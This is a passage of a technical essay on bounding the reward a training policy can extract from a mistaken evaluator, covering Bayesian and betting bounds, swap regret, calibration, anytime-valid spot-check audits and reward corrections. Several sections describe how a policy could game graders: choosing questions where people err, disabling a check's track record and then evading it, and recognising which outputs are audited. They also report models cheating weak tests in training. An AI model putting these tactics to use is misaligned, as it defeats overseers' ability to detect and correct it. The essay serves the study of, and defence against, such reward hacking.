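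The selection bound offers no protection here because it assumes that the evaluator's errors exist before the policy makes its choice, whereas this policy creates the failures itself. The policy needs to recognise valuable tasks but doesn't have to know anything about the evaluator's mistakes. The UK AISI team suggests averaging over many of a model's outputs, so that no single response decides anything important. This would help more with a forecast than with a task that needs one long piece of code.

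A policy can also choose its questions to exploit errors it didn't create. Suppose people answer 99% of a large set of questions correctly, and an argument depends on three of their answers. If the questions are a random sample, all three answers are right 97% of the time. If the policy picks the questions and knows where people go wrong, all three can be wrong every time.

The team is studying this problem for *debate*, a training method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. In a comment on the agenda, a team member describes an approach that assumes people are wrong about some unknown fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions. The debate protocol would then check whether some choice of that fraction could reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if it could. The team member acknowledges that this is still a big assumption about people, though weaker than assuming their errors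 are unbiased.

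## Is the total gain limited if the evaluator learns from its mistakes?

A grader that keeps giving a reward of 0.9 to programs worth 0.6 gives the policy 0.3 too much each time. If the grader finds out after each judgement whether the program worked, it can revise its beliefs, which limits how much error the policy can still exploit. For a grader that follows Bayes' rule, a short proof quantifies this limit.

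### The Bayesian bound

Suppose the evaluator keeps a list of hypotheses about how the policy's work turns out. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes and has a prior weight $w_\nu$. The evaluator's forecast is the weighted average $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$. Let $\mu$ be the true process, and suppose it is on the list with weight $w$. Dropping all the other terms can only make the average smaller, so $\xi(x_{1:T}) \ge w\,\mu(x_{1:T})$ for every sequence of $T$ outcomes, and

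$$\mathbb{E}\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:T})}{\xi(x_{1:T})} \le \ln\frac1w.$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the left-hand side is also a sum over judgements. Each term is the expected KL divergence $d_t$ of the evaluator's forecast from the truth at step $t$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[d_t] \le \ln\frac1w.$$

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives several limits on an evaluator's losses from this inequality. By Pinsker's inequality, as before, the overpayment on one judgement is at most $M\sqrt{d_t/2}$, where $M$ is the range of the work's possible value. For a given total, a sum of square roots is largest when all the terms are equal. Hence

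$$\text{total overpayment} \;\le\; M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(1/w)}{2}}.$$

If $w = 2^{-100}$, roughly the weight of a hypothesis that needs 100 bits to describe, the evaluator's total error is at most 69.3 nats. The total excess reward over 10,000 judgements is then at most $589M$, or about 6% of $M$ per judgement. Over a million judgements, the average excess is at most 0.6% of $M$.

To reach this limit, a policy would have to keep the evaluator's forecast slightly wrong every time. Large errors use up the budget much faster. A forecast that is off by 30 percentage points uses at least 0.18 nats, so a series of any length can contain at most 385 such forecasts on average.

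Suppose the 0.9 grader starts 99% sure that 90% of passing programs work and assigns the remaining 1% probability to the true rate of 60%. The bound on the total gain over a thousand programs is 48. The actual expected total is about 6, because broken programs quickly shift the grader's belief toward the true rate. Without learning, the total was 300.

The bound is much better when the true hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty. Suppose the evaluator accepts a program whenever it thinks the program is more likely to work than not. Whenever it makes a mistake, it has given the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the mixture's probability for the whole sequence. That probability can't fall below $2^{-100}$, so the evaluator can make at most 100 mistakes in total. For any losses between 0 and 1, Hutter proves a limit of $2\ln(1/w)$, or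 about 139.

All but the last of these limits hold only on average, and an unlucky evaluator can do much worse. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, a 2013 paper, gives an example with two hypotheses, that the outcomes are fair coin flips or that they are all ones. If the coin is fair but starts with a run of ones, the evaluator becomes nearly certain of the wrong hypothesis. With equal prior weights, the total error averages at most 0.69 nats, but it has at least a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 12 nats.

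### What the list has to contain

The bound still holds when a policy in training changes in response to the evaluator's rewards, because a hypothesis can describe how the policy reacts to earlier verdicts. But the true process then includes those reactions, and complicated behaviour has a low prior weight.

Suppose the policy changes its behaviour once, at some point in 10,000 programs. The evaluator has to divide the weight among 10,000 possible points, which adds $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats to the budget and raises the limit from $589M$ to $627M$. With a hundred changes, the limit is about $2{,}225M$, or 22% of $M$ per judgement, even if describing the new behaviours adds nothing to the budget. A policy that can keep finding new tricks can therefore keep gaining reward from the mistakes of an evaluator like this.

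*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same assumption to bound the probability that a single action causes harm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight $w$. An overseer can therefore get an upper limit on the true probability of harm by multiplying each theory's current weight by the probability of harm it predicts, taking the largest product and dividing it by $\delta w$. Using this limit to certify an action is far more demanding than the overpayment bound, because the limit depends on $w$ instead of its logarithm. With $w = 1/100$ and $\delta = 1/20$, certifying a risk below 1% requires every product to be below five in a million. With $w = 2^{-100}$, hardly any action would pass.

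### A market of Kelly bettors

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the same logarithmic limit from betting. Each hypothesis is represented by a bettor whose starting wealth equals the hypothesis's prior weight. The bettors follow Kelly's rule, and the market price is set where their bets balance. That price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When an outcome occurs, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability the bettor gave that outcome divided by the market's probability for it. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the corresponding hypothesis by the same factor.

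The post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* illustrates why with a betting game. Everyone splits all their money between two sides of a table in proportion to their beliefs. They then share the money on the losing side in proportion to what each person put on the winning side.

In the grader's case, one bettor has 99 cents and believes a program has a 90% chance of working, and a second bettor has 1 cent and believes the chance is 60%. The price of "works" is 0.897. If the first program is broken, the second bettor's wealth grows by a factor of 0.4/0.103, to 3.9 cents. A Bayesian grader would likewise raise the weight of the 60% hypothesis from 1% to 3.9%.

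The limit follows because no bettor can end up with more than all the money. Let $L$ be the market's total log loss and $L_i$ that of bettor $i$. The bettor's final wealth is $w_i e^{L-L_i}$, which is at most 1, so

$$L \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

This holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary chooses, and no bettor has to be right. The market does almost as well as its best bettor, but that may not be good enough. If the best hypothesis is wrong by an average of $\kappa$ nats per judgement, the overpayment limit becomes

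$$M\sqrt{\frac{T\,[\ln(1/w)+\kappa T]}{2}},$$

and the limit per judgement never falls below $M\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. For $\kappa = 0.01$, that is 7% of $M$.

A market can also give older outcomes less weight. When all 100 bettors in a simulation staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth moved between them more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. The price followed an average of past outcomes in which each outcome counted about 4% less than the one after it. This weighting might suit an evaluator facing a changing policy, but the price stayed volatile even though the true rate was constant.

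### Regret and Stackelberg value

An evaluator with no good hypothesis can still learn which of its actions have turned out well. Its *regret* is how much more reward it would have received by playing the best single action throughout. Its *swap regret* is how much more it would have received by consistently replacing each action it chose with another, for example by rejecting every time it accepted. An algorithm has low regret of either kind if that regret, averaged per round, goes to zero.

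*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what an opponent can win from a low-regret learner with the *Stackelberg value* $V$, the most the opponent could get by announcing a strategy in advance to a learner who then plays the best reply. Under mild conditions, the opponent can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round against any low-regret learner. If the learner has low *swap* regret, the opponent can't get more than $V$ per round in the long run.

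Consider the opponent's average strategy over all the rounds in which the learner chose some action $b$. If another action had been clearly better against that average, the learner would have large swap regret. So $b$ is nearly always a best reply to that average, as it would be if the opponent had committed to the strategy first. The opponent therefore averages at most about $V$ in those rounds, and the same holds for every other action.

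Ordinary low regret isn't enough. In this game from the paper, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the learner usually plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, as several popular algorithms do. The opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left's total soon turns negative, and Middle's is still negative from its 5,000 losses in the first half, so the learner plays Right. The opponent gains 2 in each of these rounds, for a total of about 10,000. The learner has almost no ordinary regret, since no single action would have gained it much more than zero over the whole game. Its swap regret is about 5,000, because it should have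 played Middle whenever it played Right in the second half.

The same trick can work on an evaluator that judges its checking methods by their lifetime record. A policy that makes a check look useless for a while can later do what the check would have caught.

Deng and colleagues show that ordinary low regret is enough to hold the opponent to the Stackelberg value when there are only two actions, or when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Ordinary low regret is not enough in general. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that for any algorithm with swap regret $R$ on some sequence of rewards, there is a game in which an opponent earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg total. A learner is therefore protected in every such game exactly when its swap regret is low. Known algorithms keep swap regret to the order of $\sqrt{TN\log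 N}$ over $T$ rounds with $N$ actions, which is about 180 for three actions and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

The protection can fail if the evaluator has private information, such as which kind of task matters to it today. Mansour and colleagues give a simple game where an opponent beats the benchmark by a fixed amount per round, even though the evaluator uses a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each kind of task. They also define a stronger notion of regret, and keeping that regret low does protect the evaluator. However, their algorithm's guarantee weakens as the number of possible plans grows. A plan assigns an action to each kind of task, so three actions and ten kinds of task already allow 59,049 plans.

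### Persuading an evaluator that learns

For an evaluator that approves or rejects work, one can calculate the limit directly. In the earlier persuasion example, 30% of the work is good, and a policy that designs the test can win 60% approval from an evaluator that knows how the test works. Now let the evaluator learn from experience instead. Let $g$ be the share of all work that is good and approved, and $b$ the share that is bad and approved. The evaluator is right about $g + 0.7 - b$ of the work, and it would be right about 0.7 if it rejected everything. With an average regret of $\delta$,

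$$g + 0.7 - b \ge 0.7 - \delta, \quad\text{so}\quad b \le g + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad g + b \le 0.6 + \delta.$$

An evaluator with a mistaken 40% prior approved 77% of the work in a single round of persuasion. If the evaluator learns from its mistakes, its average approval rate can't stay above 60%, whatever the policy does. At a reward of 1 per approval, the policy still gets an excess reward of 0.30, because that excess doesn't depend on a mistaken belief.

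Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove the general version for persuasion, contracts and similar problems. If the receiver's average swap regret is $\delta$, the sender can gain at most an amount proportional to $\delta$ above the Stackelberg value. This holds even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and has private information about the work, provided the receiver has no private information.

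The sender can also lose, and by more, on the order of $\sqrt\delta$. A receiver can keep its average loss to about $\delta$ while making, with probability $\sqrt\delta$, a mistake that loses it $\sqrt\delta$, and the sender may lose everything each time this happens. The sender's possible gain and loss both vanish as regret falls to zero.

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) covers receivers who don't learn and whose responses are only approximately optimal. If every action is the unique best choice in some state, small errors in the receiver's response can't change the sender's best result much. The paper also shows that a belief within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ from the correct one lowers the receiver's payoff by at most $2\varepsilon$, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the evaluator above always has a belief within 5 percentage points of the correct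 one, approval is at most 70%. A policy could reach 67% by letting through work that is 45% likely to be good.

### Calibration as protection for every decision

These guarantees apply to one decision problem at a time, but people may use an evaluator's forecasts for many decisions. Calibration covers all of them, because a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on its forecasts has any swap regret, whatever their payoffs.

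*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) turns this into a measure called the *calibration decision loss*, the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing each forecast with the true frequency behind it. For a grader that forecasts 90% when the true frequency is 60%, this loss is 1/3. The worst case is a deal that gains 1/9 if the program works and loses 1 if it is broken. The deal breaks even at 90% but loses 1/3 on average at 60%.

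The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between forecast and frequency, and it can overstate the harm to a particular decision. If events forecast at 40% and 60% actually happen 20% and 80% of the time, the gap is 20 points, but anyone who acts at a threshold of 50% still makes the right choice every time. The decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error.

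Hu and Wu also give an algorithm whose decision loss falls like $\log T/\sqrt T$ over $T$ forecasts, even when an adversary picks the outcomes. No algorithm can make the expected calibration error fall faster than $T^{-0.472}$, which is a slower rate. A classic algorithm achieves $T^{-1/3}$ for that error, and ignoring constants, Hu and Wu's rate is better only after about 24 million forecasts.

The forecasts have to be partly random. If they were deterministic, a policy could break its program whenever the forecast is above 50% and make it work otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. The algorithm prevents this by drawing each forecast at random. This works only if the policy finishes its work before it sees the draw, and a policy that can query its grader in advance would violate this condition.

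### Testing whether an evaluator is calibrated

Developers can't, in general, measure the decision loss of a grader they already have. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain why using the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Every forecast in a sample is different, so in hindsight one could replace each with the outcome. This makes the measured loss at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true loss is zero.

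One solution is to consider only some ways of reinterpreting the forecasts. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that the necessary sample size depends on how complex those reinterpretations can be. Developers can estimate the loss if the reinterpretation must never rank a higher forecast below a lower one, but not if it only has to be smooth. This is surprising because smoothness makes several other calibration measures easy to estimate.

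Bairaktari and colleagues object that order-preserving reinterpretations can miss some kinds of overconfidence and underconfidence. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, allows every reinterpretation but requires decision-makers to round the forecasts first. If this loss is at most $\alpha$, anyone who acts on suitably rounded forecasts has swap regret at most $4\alpha$.

| Measure | Reinterpretations covered | Estimation error with $T$ samples |
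|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | All | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Order-preserving | About $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Binned expected calibration error | All, after rounding | About $T^{-1/3}$ |
| Soft-binned decision loss | All, after rounding | About $T^{-1/2}\log T$ |

The rates apply to calibrated forecasters. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) introduced the cutoff measure and found that the expected calibration error is testable only if forecasts stay constant over ranges of cases. The 0.9 grader meets this condition because it outputs only 0.9 or 0. With a thousand passing programs whose true quality is known, a developer could estimate the 60% rate to within about 3 percentage points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, that is both testable and informative about decisions.

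Calibration measures that ignore tiny changes in the forecasts can miss large decision losses. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster that gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy one. Its forecasts are almost identical to those of a calibrated forecaster that always says 50%, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. Adding random noise to the forecasts limits the loss to the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the original forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of calibrated ones.

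A policy that supplies the forecasts itself can choose favourable ones and still be calibrated. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, train a predictor to serve the sender's interests while giving receivers low swap regret. With a single receiver, it does about as well as a sender who knows the full distribution and chooses from the same class of predictors. In the approval example, a policy could report 50% for whatever passes its best test and 0% for the rest. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and still get 60% approval.

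### Evaluators with limited computation

A Bayesian evaluator works out every consequence of each hypothesis at once, which real evaluators can't do. Some questions about a program are purely logical. For example, its code already determines whether it ever crashes, but working out the answer may take years.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the betting approach to such questions. It treats each mathematical statement as a share worth \$1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability as the share's price. A slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy takes polynomial time to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), states the theorem that, for any such proof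 process, some computable sequence of prices meets this criterion.

A logical inductor learns any pattern in the truth of statements that a fast program can generate, often long before it could check the statements. If nobody can efficiently predict the far digits of $\pi$, the inductor eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Any simple, repeatable trick for exploiting the evaluator's beliefs is a trading strategy, so it can't earn unlimited profits.

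But a finite gain may still be as large as a billion dollars. Among Kelly bettors, a trader who starts with a share $w$ of the money can multiply it by at most $1/w$, so we can calculate the maximum gain beforehand. The logical induction criterion doesn't specify a maximum. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only asymptotically or with poor bounds on convergence speed, and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

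### Feedback on the truth

Learning helps only if the evaluator finds out what the work was really worth. As with Kelly's bets, a second set of tests can't replace that information, because a Bayesian grader would only learn to predict the results of those tests. A logical inductor has a similar limitation, since it learns from proofs and some statements are never proved.

These bounds also take a lot of feedback to become small. For the 100-bit hypothesis, the bound on average overpayment falls below 1% of $M$ only after about 350,000 judgements. The learners in Lin and Chen need less information each time, only the payoff of the action they took, but they have to learn separately how to respond to each signal. Their swap regret is on the order of $A\sqrt{ST}$ for $A$ actions and $S$ signals. With two actions and a thousand kinds of report from the policy, it would take about 1.6 million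 rounds to bring the average swap regret per round down to 0.05, ignoring constants. Written reports are rarely identical, so an evaluator would first have to sort them into a manageable number of kinds, and the policy could exploit any differences the sorting ignores.

A grader that is shown the true outcome for only one program in a hundred would need about a hundred times as many programs to get the same amount of feedback, and would keep giving too much reward in the meantime.

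## How much is lost before spot checks reveal the mistake?

An evaluator that learns the truth about only one program in a hundred can still discover that its beliefs are wrong long before it learns the right ones. But it does need some checks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with a fixed automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests. They prove that the complete training record, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that reads only this record therefore detects wrong answers no more often than it raises false alarms.

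### Betting at the evaluator's own odds

Suppose an auditor checks whether each program in a random 1% sample works. Before each check, the auditor bets on the result at the grader's odds, starting with a stake of 1 and reinvesting everything. Against the 0.9 grader, an auditor who splits the stake 60:40 between "works" and "broken" keeps two-thirds of it when the program works and quadruples it when the program is broken.

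*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes measuring evidence against a forecaster as the factor by which a bettor multiplies the money at risk. A factor of 5 might merit attention, and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. The bets can use play money because their purpose is to collect evidence.

If the grader's odds are right, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the auditor's expected wealth never exceeds 1. Now let the auditor stop on reaching 20. Expected wealth is still at most 1, but it is also at least 20 times the probability of getting there. The chance of *ever* multiplying the stake twentyfold is therefore at most 1 in 20. In general, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

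$$P\big(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha\big) \le \alpha.$$

This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It lets the auditor look at the result after every check and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because someone who recalculates it after every observation will eventually reject a true hypothesis. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant.

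*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes the same habit among teams that deploy AI agents, who watch a reliability dashboard and ship when the number looks good enough. Its betting test doesn't require the agents' tasks to be independent, because each bet only has to be fair given what has happened so far. That matters for a policy in training, whose behaviour depends on its earlier rewards.

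### The loss before the alarm

If the grader's odds $q$ are wrong and the auditor stakes according to the true probabilities $p$, log-wealth grows by $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ per check on average, which is Kelly's rate. It reaches $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ after about $\ln 20/\mathrm{KL}$ checks. With a fraction $c$ of programs checked and an overpayment of $\delta$ per program, the loss before the alarm is approximately

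$$\frac{\delta \,\ln 20}{c\;\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}.$$

The table applies this to a grader that believes 90% of passing programs work, when spot checks cover 1% of passing programs. One unit is the full reward for one working program.

| Programs that work | Overpayment each | KL per check (nats) | Checks | Programs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.311 | 10 | 960 | 290 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.044 | 67 | 6,700 | 670 |
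| 87% | 0.03 | 0.0046 | 650 | 65,000 | 1,950 |
| 89% | 0.01 | 0.00054 | 5,500 | 555,000 | 5,550 |

Smaller errors lead to more total overpayment before spot checks reveal them. The rate of overpayment shrinks in proportion to the error, but for small errors the evidence from each check shrinks with the square of the error, since $\mathrm{KL} \approx \delta^2/2q(1-q)$. An error half as large therefore takes about four times as long to find, and the total overpayment by then is about twice as large.

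This applies only if the grader judges enough programs for spot checks to reveal the mistake. Over 100,000 programs, an error of about 2.4 percentage points does the most damage, a loss of 2,400. A smaller error probably goes undetected, but it does less damage over that many programs.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of checks, because wealth moves in jumps and usually overshoots 20. In the 60% case, detection takes nearly 12 checks on average, which raises the expected loss to about 350. A better test wouldn't help much. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that for independent checks of a fixed policy, any test that is sure to find the error eventually and has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/\mathrm{KL}$ checks on average.

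Checking programs at twice the rate halves the loss, because the alarm still comes after the same number of checks. Demanding stronger evidence increases the loss, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies it by only 2.3.

### When the auditor doesn't know the true rate

An auditor who already knew that 60% of the programs work would not need to bet. The 60:40 split makes money only if fewer than about 77% of the programs work. If the true rate is 87%, the auditor tends to lose money and will probably never raise the alarm.

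Ramdas and colleagues describe two remedies. The auditor can estimate the rate from earlier checks and bet on the estimate, adjusted slightly so that the stake never rides on a single outcome. Or the auditor can divide the stake among many possible rates at the start and let each part grow or shrink separately. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, use a version of the second method, Thomas Cover's "universal portfolio". After $n$ checks, its log-wealth is behind that of the best fixed split, chosen in hindsight, by at most

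$$\frac{\ln(n+1)}{2} + \ln 2.$$

By this bound, the auditor in the 60% case needs about 17 checks instead of 10, and the loss rises from 290 to about 500. In the 87% case, the auditor needs about 1,600 checks instead of 650, and the loss is about 4,800. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that the extra checks become a negligible share of the total as the auditor demands stronger evidence. But Agrawal and colleagues show that some extra checks are unavoidable if the standard of evidence stays fixed while the errors get smaller. For some arbitrarily small errors, every test needs on the order of $\ln\ln(1/\mathrm{KL})/\mathrm{KL}$ checks.

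The auditor also may not know when the policy goes bad. Suppose the grader is right for the first 100 checks, and the auditor bets 60:40 throughout. The auditor loses 22.6 nats of log-wealth over those checks and needs another 73 checks to win it back after the policy goes bad. An auditor who divides the stake equally among 100 possible starting points loses at most 4.6 nats, which takes about 15 checks to win back.

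### Looking where the errors are

Auditors usually have some idea of where to look. Suppose 90% is the right rate for nine-tenths of the tasks, but only 60% of the programs work on the remaining tenth, so that 87% work overall. An auditor who checks at random needs about 650 checks to discover this, and by then the grader has lost 1,950 units. An auditor with the same budget who checks only the bad tenth needs about ten, and the grader loses 29 units.

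In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what an auditor can prove with such a search. The auditor tests the claim that the system meets a required accuracy in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. In each round the auditor uses everything learned so far to choose a group, draws a random case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. If the claim is true, none of these bets is favourable, so Ville's inequality holds however the auditor chooses the groups.

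Failing to find a weakness is weaker evidence, since the auditor may be bad at searching. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second bet, against the claim that this auditor's search will have settled on a failing group within a budget of $m$ cases. They prove three things:

- Before case $m$, no valid test can reject the auditor's claim more often than its false-alarm rate, because the search might still succeed.
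- In the limit of a large budget, passing the audit means that the system has no failing group, but only if the auditor's search would eventually settle on one whenever one exists.
- The auditor can run both tests at once without a stricter threshold, because the two claims can't both be true.

A test of the method used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor that knew about the weakness could expose it with 15 to 25 cases. An auditor that had to learn where to look needed more cases, but did much better than auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance. Auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty system. Their verdicts were statistically correct, because the system had passed those particular audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the system was sound.

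The second experiment used a real system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, ranging from 58% to 100% by category. The auditor didn't see the categories, but it learned to sample less accurate ones more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

Others use betting tests to compare models. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) aims to produce a full ranking. It cites work by Hsu and Shekhar, who choose the test prompts that make the bettor's wealth grow fastest.

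### Monitoring a range of beliefs

A grader might claim only that between 85% and 95% of passing programs work. A bet against this claim is fair only if it has no expected profit at any rate in that range. If the true rate is 60%, the auditor's best strategy is to bet as if the grader had claimed 85%, and the auditor needs about 16 checks to raise the alarm instead of 10. If the true rate is 87%, the claim is correct, so there is no mistake to detect.

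Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* for autonomous agents, whose safety proofs depend on a model of their surroundings. The model gives a range for the probability of each possible next event. The researchers prove that for every valid monitor of such a model, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early on every sequence of events the model allows. Designers can therefore limit themselves to betting monitors without delaying the alarm on any of these sequences.

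How soon a monitor raises the alarm depends on what it has to learn. In one example, an agent walks along a line of 13 cells, and the model leaves out a steady wind to the right. A monitor given the wind in advance would raise the alarm after about 130 steps on average. One that used the agent's coordinates took about 350 steps, one that used only the probability the model assigned to each outcome took about 1,200, and one that estimated the wind separately in every cell took about 2,100. This suggests that an auditor of AI-written code could detect mistakes sooner by pooling evidence from similar kinds of task, even if a separate estimate for each kind would eventually be more accurate.

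Kurečka and colleagues compared monitors on 925 test cases across 23 simulated environments. In 148 of these cases, the environment was consistent with the model, so any alarm was false. Every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. In the other cases, their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which a fully informed monitor raised the alarm, while two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. The environments were small and had a finite list of possible events, so they were much simpler than a coding agent's work.

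### Correcting the reward

An alarm tells the evaluator to stop, but random checks can also remove the expected overpayment from the first program on. Let $r$ be the reward the grader gives and $v$ the program's true value. With probability $c$, the auditor checks the program and adds $(v-r)/c$ to its reward. The average reward for that program is then

$$r + c\cdot\frac{v-r}{c} = v,$$

whatever the grader believed. At a 1% checking rate, a plain refund after a failed check would lower the average reward for a broken program only from 0.9 to 0.891.

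The correction has to be large because each checked program stands in for a hundred. At 1%, a checked program that works scores 0.9 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.9, and a broken program that is caught scores 0.9 − 0.9/0.01 = −89.1. The variance of the corrected reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) + \left(\frac1c - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\big[(v-r)^2\big].$$

In the running example, the average squared error is 0.33:

| Programs checked | Score of a caught broken program | Average reward | Standard deviation |
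|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −89.1 | 0.60 | 5.7 |
| 10% | −8.1 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 50% | −0.9 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

A developer would need about 3,300 programs to estimate a policy's average true value with a standard error of 0.1 if 1% of programs were checked, but only 24 if every program were checked. A more accurate grader makes the estimate less noisy because its scores need smaller corrections.

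### Random checks in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried such corrections on language models in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained two small models on coding and arithmetic tasks with weak tests that the models could cheat. At the start, about a quarter of the answers were cheats. A stronger test could tell which answers were genuine, but the training budget allowed it on only 28% to 33% of the answers that passed the weak tests.

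They used GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the algorithm uses only the difference from that average, the correction makes the expected update equal to the one from checking every answer, as intended. But GRPO often also divides by the group's standard deviation. One caught cheat with a very negative score then makes all the other answers in its group look about equally good, including any cheats the auditor missed.

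Li and colleagues calculate the effect for a group of four cheats and four failed answers. The expected push on the cheats is −0.468 with full checking, +0.468 with no checking, and +0.016 with the correction. The correction therefore still leaves the cheats very slightly encouraged.

In the arithmetic runs, the correction suppressed cheating, but the models were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with the researchers' own method. A second correction, which avoids the problem with the standard deviation, left them 8.0 to 11.5 points behind. Checking every answer came within about two points of the researchers' method, so the noise and the choice of which answers to check must account for most of the gap.

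Their method does not aim to be right on average. It first checks the questions on which the fewest answers pass, because GRPO reinforces an undetected cheat most strongly there, and it gives a caught cheat a fixed score well below that of an honest failure. In the coding runs, cheating fell close to zero within about ten steps. With random checks under the same penalty and budget rule, cheating was still at 36% to 56% late in training, depending on whether the checks covered whole groups or single answers. These random checks didn't divide the penalty by the checking rate, so their failure isn't evidence against that correction.

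Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, also accept some bias in exchange for less noise. They train models on many labels from an AI judge and a few from people. Except in a special case, any unbiased combination has a variance of at least the order of $1/n$ with $n$ human labels, however many AI labels there are. Their method therefore applies only part of the measured correction. If the judge's bias is $B$ and the variance of its measured error is $S$ for a single label, the best fraction is approximately

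$$\frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}.$$

If we apply this formula to the grader's average reward after ten checks, it gives 79% of the correction when 60% of the programs work and 7% when 87% do. The method does well on average error, and it beat earlier ways of combining the labels in tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters. But it would leave most of a small excess in reward uncorrected, and small excesses cause the largest losses before an alarm.

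*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) instead uses the trusted labels to calibrate the judge, whose probability then serves as the reward. Moya and colleagues use the checks to change the direction of each training update, away from accepted errors and towards correct answers. They prove that this reduces accepted errors and increases correct answers at the current policy, provided the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the faulty reward. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell while reward rose, and adding the correction reversed the trend.

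### What the checks have to be like

All of this depends on the policy not knowing which programs the auditor will check. Suppose a policy can recognise them, and writes working programs for those and broken ones for the rest. At a 1% checking rate, the broken programs earn 0.9 each and the working ones earn 10.9 each, so the average reward is 1 while the average true value is 0.01. The correction has raised the gap between reward and true value from 0.89 to 0.99, and the betting auditor finds only that the grader's scores are too low. Auditors can prevent this by drawing the sample after the policy has submitted its work.

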